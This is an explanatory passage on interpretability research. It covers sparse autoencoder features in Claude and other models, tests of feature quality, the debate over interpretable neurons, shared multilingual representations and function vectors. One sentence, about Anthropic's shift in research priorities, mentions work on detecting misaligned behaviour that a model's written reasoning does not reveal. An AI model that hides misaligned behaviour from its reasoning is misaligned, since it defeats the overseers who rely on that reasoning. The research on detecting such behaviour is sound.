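The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Training adjusts the weights w, the offsets b and c, and the directions d to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is small when the reconstruction x̂ is close to the original activation. The second term, scaled by λ, penalizes feature activity, which pushes the SAE to describe each activation with few features.

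The example with three concepts shows why the penalty matters. Suppose the dictionary already contains the right three directions, the activation is (2, 0) and λ is 0.1. The SAE can reconstruct the activation perfectly with the "bridge" feature alone, at an activity of 2, for a penalty of 0.2. Activities of 3, 1 and 1 also reconstruct it perfectly, because 3 × (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) + (−0.5, −0.87) is also (2, 0), but the penalty is then 0.5. Training therefore favours using the bridge feature alone. A real SAE starts with random directions and has to learn the dictionary as well.

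Researchers don't specify what an SAE's features should mean. After training, they look at the texts on which a feature is most active and describe what those texts have in common, or have a language model do it.

### A bridge and a bug in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

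One feature is most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. To check this description, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 pieces of text on which the feature was active. Text that activated it strongly was consistently about the bridge, while text that activated it weakly was sometimes about other bridges and landmarks. It was also the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every other language they tried. It responded to photographs of the bridge too, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers fixed the feature's activity at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to say it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

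Another feature stands for errors in computer programs, which are more abstract than a bridge. The researchers first saw it respond to a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in Python code, then tested whether it detected only Python typos or typos in general. The feature was active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, where nothing is misspelled. Raising its activity on correct code made Claude produce an error message. Making its activity strongly negative on faulty code made Claude predict the output the program would have had without the bug.

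These tests are good evidence of invariance, and the interventions show that the directions affect the model's behaviour. But ten times the maximum activity is far outside the normal range, so setting a feature that high gives weaker evidence of how the model ordinarily uses it. Switching features off is a gentler test. Claude tends to continue the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' with "sad". The two features whose removal most reduced its preference for "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, although the prompt does not mention sadness. The most active features are often not the important ones. In a question about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect on the answer.

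The bridge and error features are selected examples. Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and found that a language model could explain the features much better. But a feature can be easy to explain without being general. Many features for code syntax worked in Python and Java but not in more distant languages such as Haskell. The error feature was the only concrete exception the researchers had found.

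They also had more trouble measuring the opposite mistake, where the concept is present but the feature is inactive. This matters because there are reasons to expect SAEs to make this mistake.

### Splitting, merging and absorption

The features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary. One San Francisco feature in the smallest of three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven narrower features in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. Someone who looked only at the largest dictionary might conclude that the model has eleven narrow concepts and no general one.

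In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied whether some dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features can't be broken into smaller parts. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the change in reconstruction. A feature that improved the reconstruction contained information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented.

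They found many features of both types, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Even very large dictionaries may be incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended strongly on how often it occurred in the training data. They estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion active features to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

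Besides adding missing concepts and dividing existing ones, larger dictionaries contain some features that each resemble several features of a smaller dictionary, because the penalty on activity favours such combinations. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions of length 1 for "blue" and "square". An SAE can describe a blue square with two features, each with an activity of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. It can also use a single "blue square" feature that points halfway between them, with an activity of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect either way. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary would contain six features, and a larger one might contain all nine combinations instead. The larger dictionary would have a lower loss, even though the network computes with separate colours and shapes.

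To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained more SAEs on the feature directions that the original SAEs had learned. A feature for Albert Einstein in GPT-2, for instance, broke down into parts including ones for scientists, Germany and famous people. They conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit their task and not expect a larger dictionary to reveal the model's basic units.

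Feature absorption has a similar cause but leaves gaps in general features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2025) found features that seemed to detect words beginning with a particular letter but were inactive on some of those words. Suppose an SAE has one feature for "begins with S" and another for the word "short". Both apply whenever "short" occurs, so the SAE can reduce its penalty by adding the "begins with S" direction to the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off. The general feature then covers every word beginning with S except "short". The model's own activations may still contain the information that all these words, including "short", begin with S, and a probe can find it.

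An SAE may therefore represent the most abstract features worst, since a general concept is always present when one of its special cases is. A narrow feature, or one with odd exceptions, is only weak evidence that the model lacks the general concept. A feature that stays general across languages or formats is better evidence that the model has the concept, because the penalty does not push the SAE to create generality that the activations lack.

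### Dictionaries for random networks

Random networks are a difficult baseline for SAEs, as they were for probes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They took 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe them. The language model then saw texts with certain tokens marked and had to judge from the description whether the feature was active on those tokens.

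Scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that even two occurrences of "bridge" started out unrelated, and scores fell to near chance. As with probes, the high scores of random networks therefore seem to reflect largely which words the network received. For example, a feature active only on "bridge" is easy to describe even if it isn't a learned concept.

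Heap and colleagues did find that features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while features in random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. This is what we would expect if training makes later layers more abstract. But responding to a wide range of tokens does not prove that a feature stands for a concept, because the features in the control condition, which responded to noise, also had a wide range.

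### Dictionaries that are partly random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether SAEs can find features when the correct features are already known. They then randomized parts of the SAE while leaving the language model intact.

They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four modern SAE designs on these activations, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time to match the data. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some SAE feature was above 0.8.

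When all directions were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67 per cent of the variance. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active features for every activation and sets the rest to zero, a stricter limit than in the other designs. Its success shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions.

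In a more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others, as some concepts are in language. All four designs now explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with a dictionary that is mostly wrong.

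For real activations, there is no list of correct features to compare with. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and made three kinds of partly random SAE for comparison:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random feature directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns when to use them.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
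- A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what each feature responds to, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four standard measures. Explained variance measures how well an SAE reconstructs the network's activity. Interpretability is how accurately a language model can predict, from a description of a feature, whether a text activates that feature. Sparse probing selects the single feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other texts, and measures how well a classifier does using only that feature. Causal editing transfers feature activities from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris.

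| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These headline results come from two different partly random SAEs. The soft-frozen decoder produced the scores for explained variance and causal editing, and the fully frozen decoder produced the score for sparse probing. The fully frozen decoder scored only 0.57 on explained variance and 0.55 on causal editing. Across all models and layers tested, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. They were better in all 30 on explained variance.

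The partly random SAEs can also still learn a lot. In the soft-frozen decoder, a direction of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any concept, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. In both SAEs with a restricted decoder, the encoder was also free to learn when each feature should be active, and the interpretability and sparse probing tests measure only that.

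The frozen encoder is a better test of whether random features look meaningful, and the gap was larger there. Only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, but sparse probing still reached 0.64, where guessing would give 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this is partly because some of 73,728 random features will match almost any concept by chance.

The study shows that good benchmark scores don't establish that an SAE has found the features a model uses. It doesn't show that SAE features are meaningless, and Korznikov and colleagues describe it as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on the method. It also doesn't directly undermine the evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which researchers tested on new languages, on images and by intervention. Korznikov and colleagues didn't run such tests on the features of partly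 random SAEs. If those features passed as often as those of ordinary SAEs, the evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge feature would be much weaker.

### Circles, curves and hierarchies

An SAE also represents each feature as a single direction, which does not suit some concepts. The days of the week, for example, fit a circle better than a straight line, because a line from Monday to Sunday would put those two days far apart even though Monday follows Sunday.

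Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, searched for such shapes by grouping SAE features that point in similar directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. They found the circle of days in GPT-2 small this way, and also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. To test whether Mistral and Llama use these circles, they moved activations around the circle while the models worked on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and the answers changed accordingly. Circles can thus play a similar role in large language models and in small networks that learn modular addition.

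Other concepts lie on curves. *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes curves for historical years and a curve of words arranged by their final sounds. Perfect rhymes for "-ore", such as "door", lie at one end of the rhyme curve, near-rhymes such as "car" are further along, and poor rhymes such as "wire" are at the other end. An SAE can describe such a curve only piece by piece. For the rhyme curve, the SAE had separate features for words beginning with "Hor", words beginning with "Port" and names containing "tor" or "kor", among others. Each of these seems to be about spelling, and none of their descriptions mentions rhyme. Goodfire calls this shattering, and it is another way a dictionary of narrow features can conceal a more general concept.

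Following the curve also matters for interventions. Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next image of a car in a valley, and found that its activations for different positions of the car lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another place. This was a simple simulated world with one moving object, so the result does not show how often this happens in language models.

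Categories often have no natural order, as with mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, so they need a shape other than a line. Park and colleagues (2024), who also studied the step from "animal" to "mammal", proposed that each category in such a set has its own vector and that these vectors form the corners of a simplex, which is a tetrahedron for four categories. They tested their account of hierarchies on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in Gemma and Llama 3. As with the angle of that step, the shape alone is weak evidence, because almost any four vectors in a space with so many dimensions form a tetrahedron.

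### Are neurons legible after all?

Researchers began looking for better features because neurons seemed too tangled to study. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, gave up on neurons too early, though he calls this a working hypothesis. He took part in the original work on the polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1 and now works at Goodfire.

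Cammarata thinks that the neurons in InceptionV1 were messy because the tools for interpreting them were weak and the architecture's last layers learned poorly. He disputes the view that a network that runs out of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones because those concepts rarely interfere with each other, which would make it largely arbitrary which concepts share a neuron. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent are in a network with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data.

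The two views make different predictions about smaller networks. If superposition is responsible, a network with fewer neurons should mix more unrelated concepts in each one. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones stood for broader concepts instead. One neuron in a small network might cover cars in general, while larger networks had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

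His main estimate for language models concerns Qwen3-32B. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and the two signs can have different functions, so he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. In preliminary audits, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Cammarata points out that the new percentages depend on what counts as one function and on how much weak activity researchers include.

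He argues that much of the remaining disorder comes from recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron detected two unrelated things. If this process is common, it is also a way for neurons to move from surface forms to concepts, since this one began with a string of letters and came to respond to different wordings of one idea.

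Several other studies support parts of this picture:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description of a model's computations in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of SAE features.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion to Cammarata's essay, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. From a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell texts that activate it from random texts with 95 per cent accuracy, though random texts are an easy contrast.
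- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream rather than what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

One of Shone and Dunlap's examples shows that a legible neuron need not represent a concept. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when the next word should begin the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it should name the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs if judged by its inputs, but only the job of producing a particular word if judged by its output. Even if 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, it is still unclear how many of those jobs are general.

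The number of neurons involved is another difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person could understand all of those neurons and still not have a short explanation of the model's prediction. The post does not test Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent, but a test is planned next.

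Even if each neuron responded to only one concept, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. A feed-forward layer typically has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions in which the neurons write to the stream cannot all be perpendicular. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used activations from the residual stream, so their features and Cammarata's neurons describe different parts of a network. Conversely, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can respond to several concepts without superposition, for instance if a layer has no more concepts than neurons but the concepts' directions don't line up with single neurons.

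In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to working directly on problems in making advanced AI safe. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's team had also shifted its focus from breaking whole models down into interpretable parts to nearer-term safety work, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. The safety work includes detecting misaligned behaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal.

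## The same concept in different languages and formats

Researchers test a neuron, a feature or a direction for invariance by changing an input's surface form while keeping its content fixed. Translation works well for this because "the opposite of small" and "le contraire de petit" mean the same thing but share almost no tokens. Researchers can also change the layout, for example from a list of word pairs to a multiple-choice question.

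*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) formally defines a representation f as invariant when f(t(x)) = f(x) for any input x that expresses a concept and every change t that preserves its meaning. A language model's whole activation can't be invariant in this sense, because it also has to carry information about the language and layout of the answer. A single component might come close, and researchers need a way to measure how close.

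### Measuring invariance with a similarity matrix

Researchers can use representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, to test whether a network component represents the same content similarly across languages and formats, without training a classifier. They record the component's output for many prompts, compute the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs, and check whether the pairs with the same content are the most similar.

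Suppose four prompts illustrate two relations, opposites ("hot → cold") and categories ("apple → fruit"), each once as a list and once as multiple choice. An invented attention head gives these similarities:

| | Opposites, list | Opposites, choice | Categories, list | Categories, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites, list | 1 | | | |
| Opposites, choice | 0.8 | 1 | | |
| Categories, list | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | |
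| Categories, choice | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |

The two highest similarities between different prompts, 0.8 and 0.7, belong to the two pairs that share a relation. To turn this into a score, researchers make a design matrix with a 1 for those pairs and a 0 for the other four. They then rank the entries of each matrix and correlate the ranks (Spearman's correlation). The six similarities get ranks 1 to 6. In the design matrix, the tied zeros each get rank 2.5 and the tied ones each get 5.5. The correlation is 0.83, the highest possible here because the ties keep it below 1.

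If another head gave 0.8 and 0.7 to the pairs that share a layout, and 0.4 and 0.3 to the pairs that share a relation, its score for relation would be 0. Its score for layout, computed with a design matrix that marks pairs with the same layout, would be 0.83. RSA can therefore separate components that track content from those that track form. Like a probe, though, it doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

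### "Small" in English, French and Chinese

In the best-known experiment on languages, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. To trace which features led to each answer, they used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers. They compared the features across languages. They also divided the computation into an operation (finding an opposite), an operand ("small") and an output language, and tried to change each one separately by intervening in the model.

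To change the operation, the researchers suppressed the antonym features at the end of the sentence and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the sentence. To change the operand, they replaced features for size with features for heat, again from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. Finally, they replaced the early features that identify the text's language, and the answer changed language but kept its meaning.

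These swaps are evidence of both invariance and use, because features from an English prompt had the expected effect on French and Chinese sentences. The researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their activity in the original prompt, which is unnaturally strong, although the answer began to change at about four times in every language. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three sentences, but only 10 were influential enough on all three to appear in every simplified diagram. The antonym features also seem to produce "large" partly by changing where attention heads attend, an important step that the method can't trace.

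Lindsey and colleagues chose this example because their method worked on it, and they estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. So they also measured how often languages share features in general. They took paragraphs on many topics and their translations, and divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If 60 features are active on an English paragraph, 50 on its French translation and 30 on both, the overlap is 30/80, or 0.375. They used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

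Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were shared much more often. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for English-Chinese and French-Chinese, pairs of languages that don't share an alphabet. Larger models may therefore have more general concepts, but with only two models compared, differences other than size could explain the result.

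Overlap also rises with the length of the text, which could mean that the measure includes features unrelated to meaning, such as those for position. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, checked this by comparing single sentences from English and French paragraphs. The last sentence of a paragraph shared more features with its translation than the first sentence did. In unrelated paragraphs, last sentences shared fewer features than first sentences did. This suggests that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more of the paragraph, though the researchers describe the results as preliminary.

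### Grammar across languages

Grammatical categories are a harder case than "small", because languages mark them in different ways and some don't mark them at all. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied categories such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages, using Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They trained a probe for each category in each language and found the 32 sparse-autoencoder features with the most influence on each probe.

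Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and one was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. When the researchers edited Llama 3's activations to remove every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61 per cent. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64 per cent, so a small set of very general features accounted for most of the effect.

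Removing features in this way shows what the probes rely on, which may differ from what the model relies on. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on the model's output. So they also changed one feature at a time while Llama 3 translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected other grammatical categories, but for some categories changing one feature wasn't enough. The feature values also had to be tuned for each language and category.

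The autoencoders were trained mostly on English text, which may have inflated the overlap. A feature specific to Turkish grammar, for example, could exist in the model but be missing from the dictionary.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) avoided dictionaries in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They took pairs of sentences such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are", and searched for a single direction in the model's activations along which swapping the values makes the model switch between "is" and "are". They then used the same direction on sentences in other languages. The study covered three grammatical constructions, 15 languages and four models of 1 to 3.4 billion weights.

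Directions found in one language worked far better in other languages than on unrelated constructions or arbitrary answers. The sentences were close translations, so a direction might have encoded particular words, such as "is" and its translations. But directions also worked with new answer words in the two constructions where the researchers could test this.

Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar, so grammatical concepts are shared less between more distant languages. Unlike the comparison of Claude models, this study found no significant overall effect of model size, but its models covered a much narrower range of sizes.

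### Separating a word's meaning from its language

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model represents a word's meaning separately from its language or always combines the two. They gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, each beginning with five examples. One asked it to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the residual stream at the last position of the Italian prompt into the same position in the Chinese prompt, one layer at a time.

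When the researchers copied an early layer, up to layer 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". When they copied a layer from 12 to about 16, it gave "limone", the Italian word for "lemon". When they copied a later layer, it gave "libro", the Italian word for "book". The output language therefore reached the last position at an earlier layer than the meaning did, and for a few layers the researchers could change the language without changing the meaning.

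This result still allowed for the possibility that the model represents "German book" as a unit and translates it by a rule specific to German and Italian. To test that, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" from prompts with five different input languages and put the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt in place of "lemon". If the activation for each language is a shared part plus a language part, averaging keeps the shared part:

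average = z(book) + average of z(language)

The model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability when the researchers averaged across languages than when they used a single language. If meaning and language were inseparable, the average should have been a confusing mixture. Averaging over different prompts in the same language brought no such gain. The gain from averaging across languages also appeared in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Qwen 1.5 7B.

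When Dumas and colleagues inserted the same averages into a prompt that asked for a dictionary definition, the model wrote definitions about as good as those it gave for the word itself. This suggests that the model uses the same representation of a concept in different tasks as well as in different languages. However, all these words named simple things that a picture can show, and the researchers did not test words without close equivalents in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

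### Does the shared space lean towards English?

More than 90 per cent of Llama 3's training text was English, so a representation that all languages share might be an English one. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make important decisions in a space close to English. They used the logit lens, which takes the matrix that converts the last layer's vector into token scores and applies it to earlier layers. While Llama 3.1 70B was writing a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the middle layers gave "water" and "lake" before the model produced "eau" and "lac". Grammatical words such as "du" didn't appear in English first.

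They counted how often this happened in 720 generated sentences per model. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared in earlier layers for 71 per cent of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69 per cent in Mixtral 8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B and 41 per cent in Aya 23 35B, which had been trained on the most languages.

The logit lens can make a representation look more English than it is. It expresses every vector as a token, so a vector that stands for water in no particular language will come out as "water" if it lies slightly closer to the English word than to the others. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar closeness to English in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose multilingual features for "large" connect more strongly to English output words. Output in other languages depends more on additional features for a word in a given language. They conclude that the representation is multilingual but that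 English is the default output.

Another of Schut and colleagues' findings fits this account less well. They pushed the models towards a topic by adding a vector to the models' activations. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the output language. If the models' internal space were fully language-neutral, both should work about equally well. A possible explanation is that models trained mainly on English represent English sentences more clearly, so averages over those sentences contain less noise.

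Models seem able to form a shared space without English dominating their training data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, and *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) both cite research in which shared representations formed largely regardless of the mix of languages in the training data. Models also don't need many translated texts to connect languages. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compared models trained on Finnish and English with different amounts of translated text. In every model, nearly 60 per cent of the neurons in layers 14 and 15 carried almost no information about whether the input was in Finnish or English.

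Similar content can lead networks to develop similar representations even when they are trained separately on different languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) examined one model trained only on English and another trained only on German. Their activations for translated sentences had a similar structure, and a matrix that maps one model's activations to the other's could transfer factual content. But these representations have to be mapped onto each other, as with the Othello networks that used two notations, so they are weaker evidence of a shared concept than a single feature that responds to both languages.

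### Function vectors

A prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" never names the relation, so the model has to infer it from the examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports a compact representation of this inferred task. With activation patching, the researchers measured how much each attention head's average output on intact prompts raised the probability of the correct answer in prompts with shuffled answers. After averaging over many tasks, they selected the set A of heads with the largest effects, which had ten members in GPT-J. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs ā on that task:

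v = Σ ā(ℓ, j), for all heads (ℓ, j) in A

They then added the vector to prompts with a single word and no examples. On six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and plurals, average accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only words that the models handled correctly when given ten examples. The vectors had little effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they start a computation that later layers carry out, rather than containing the answer.

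Function vectors also worked in new prompt formats. Across 20 of these formats, adding a function vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy without examples from about 6 to 40 per cent. Given such results, many researchers treated function vectors as representations of the underlying relation.

Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, give further evidence of generality. They extracted vectors for translation from English into a single language and tested them on 120 English words and ten target languages. In three models with 2 to 3 billion weights, a vector extracted for one target language moved the correct translations in all ten languages up the ranking of likely next tokens. When the word was "password", for example, the tokens that gained most in Gemma 2 2B included Italian, French, Spanish and Russian words. Six to eight of the ten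 most important heads, depending on the model, were the same for every target language. The vectors are general in that they work across target languages, but they leave out part of the translation task because they don't specify which language to translate into.

### Seven relations in three formats

All these tests measure whether a function vector from one format has an effect elsewhere. In February 2026, Opiełka and colleagues tested whether different formats produce the same vector. They used seven relations: opposites, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tense and plurals. Each appeared as a list in English, a list in another language and an English multiple-choice question. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, which gave about 550,000 pairs to compare for each attention head. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen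 2.5 7B and 72B.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors grouped by format. Their average cosine similarity was 0.90 among prompts with the same type of question, but vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between lists and multiple choice. Multiple-choice prompts still formed their own group when the researchers had the model answer with a word instead of a letter, so the grouping was not only due to the type of answer required.

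The researchers then used RSA to find the heads whose outputs depended most on the relation and least on the format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. Concept vectors grouped by relation across all three formats, though not perfectly. Their average similarity across prompts with the same question type was 0.55, so they still contained some information about format.

The five most invariant heads, by RSA score, and the five most influential, by causal effect, don't overlap in any of the models. This isn't surprising, because Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and two random sets of five would almost never share one. The separation is less clean further down the ranking. The top 100 heads of each kind have 28 in common in Llama 3.1 8B and 39 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with about 10 and 13 expected by chance.

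The method of finding influential heads could also have favoured those tied to a format, because it copied activations between prompts of the same format. Opiełka and colleagues therefore copied activations between formats in Llama 3.1 70B. The five most influential heads again included between one and four of the usual function-vector heads and none of the top concept-vector heads. This is fairly good evidence about which heads matter in list prompts. But copying into multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer by at most 0.02, so the test provides little evidence about which heads matter there.

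### The opposite of "salty"

To see what the vectors do to a model's output, the researchers wrote prompts that mix two tasks. Three examples pair English words with their opposites, two translate English words into French, and the last line contains only "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49 per cent probability to "sa", the start of the French translation "salé", and 2 per cent to "sweet". The researchers then added a vector for opposites taken from separate prompts in one of the three formats. These tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points:

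| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English list | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French list | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The function vector from English lists worked best of all. The one from French lists promoted the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet", so it carried both the relation and the language. The one from multiple-choice questions mainly promoted the bracket that precedes an answer letter. Concept vectors promoted "sweet" regardless of the language or format they came from.

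This example covers one word in one model, and the researchers had used prompts about opposites to choose the number of heads and the strength of the vectors. But across relations and in all four models, concept vectors taken from different formats also had more similar effects on the output than function vectors taken from different formats did. The earlier study, from 2025, found a weaker result for opposites, in which both kinds of vector had almost no effect when they came from multiple-choice questions.

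Concept vectors also seem to represent "opposite" rather than "English opposite". In another version of the test, the prompt listed Spanish opposites mixed with translations from Spanish into English. A concept vector from English lists made the Spanish opposite more likely, for example "muerto" (dead) after "vivo" (alive), so the language came from the prompt. Function vectors from Spanish lists, by contrast, promoted French words in the original test almost as much as vectors from French lists did. They seem to carry a general signal for "foreign language", which fits Laiyk and colleagues' finding that one translation vector promotes words in many languages.

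### Detection, execution or a backup

Concept vectors can apparently strengthen a relation that is already in the prompt, but their main weakness is that they can rarely introduce one. In the 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues added vectors for opposites to prompts with no examples. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly about 50 per cent of the time with function vectors and 14 per cent with concept vectors. For the 70B model, the figures were 58 and 2 per cent.

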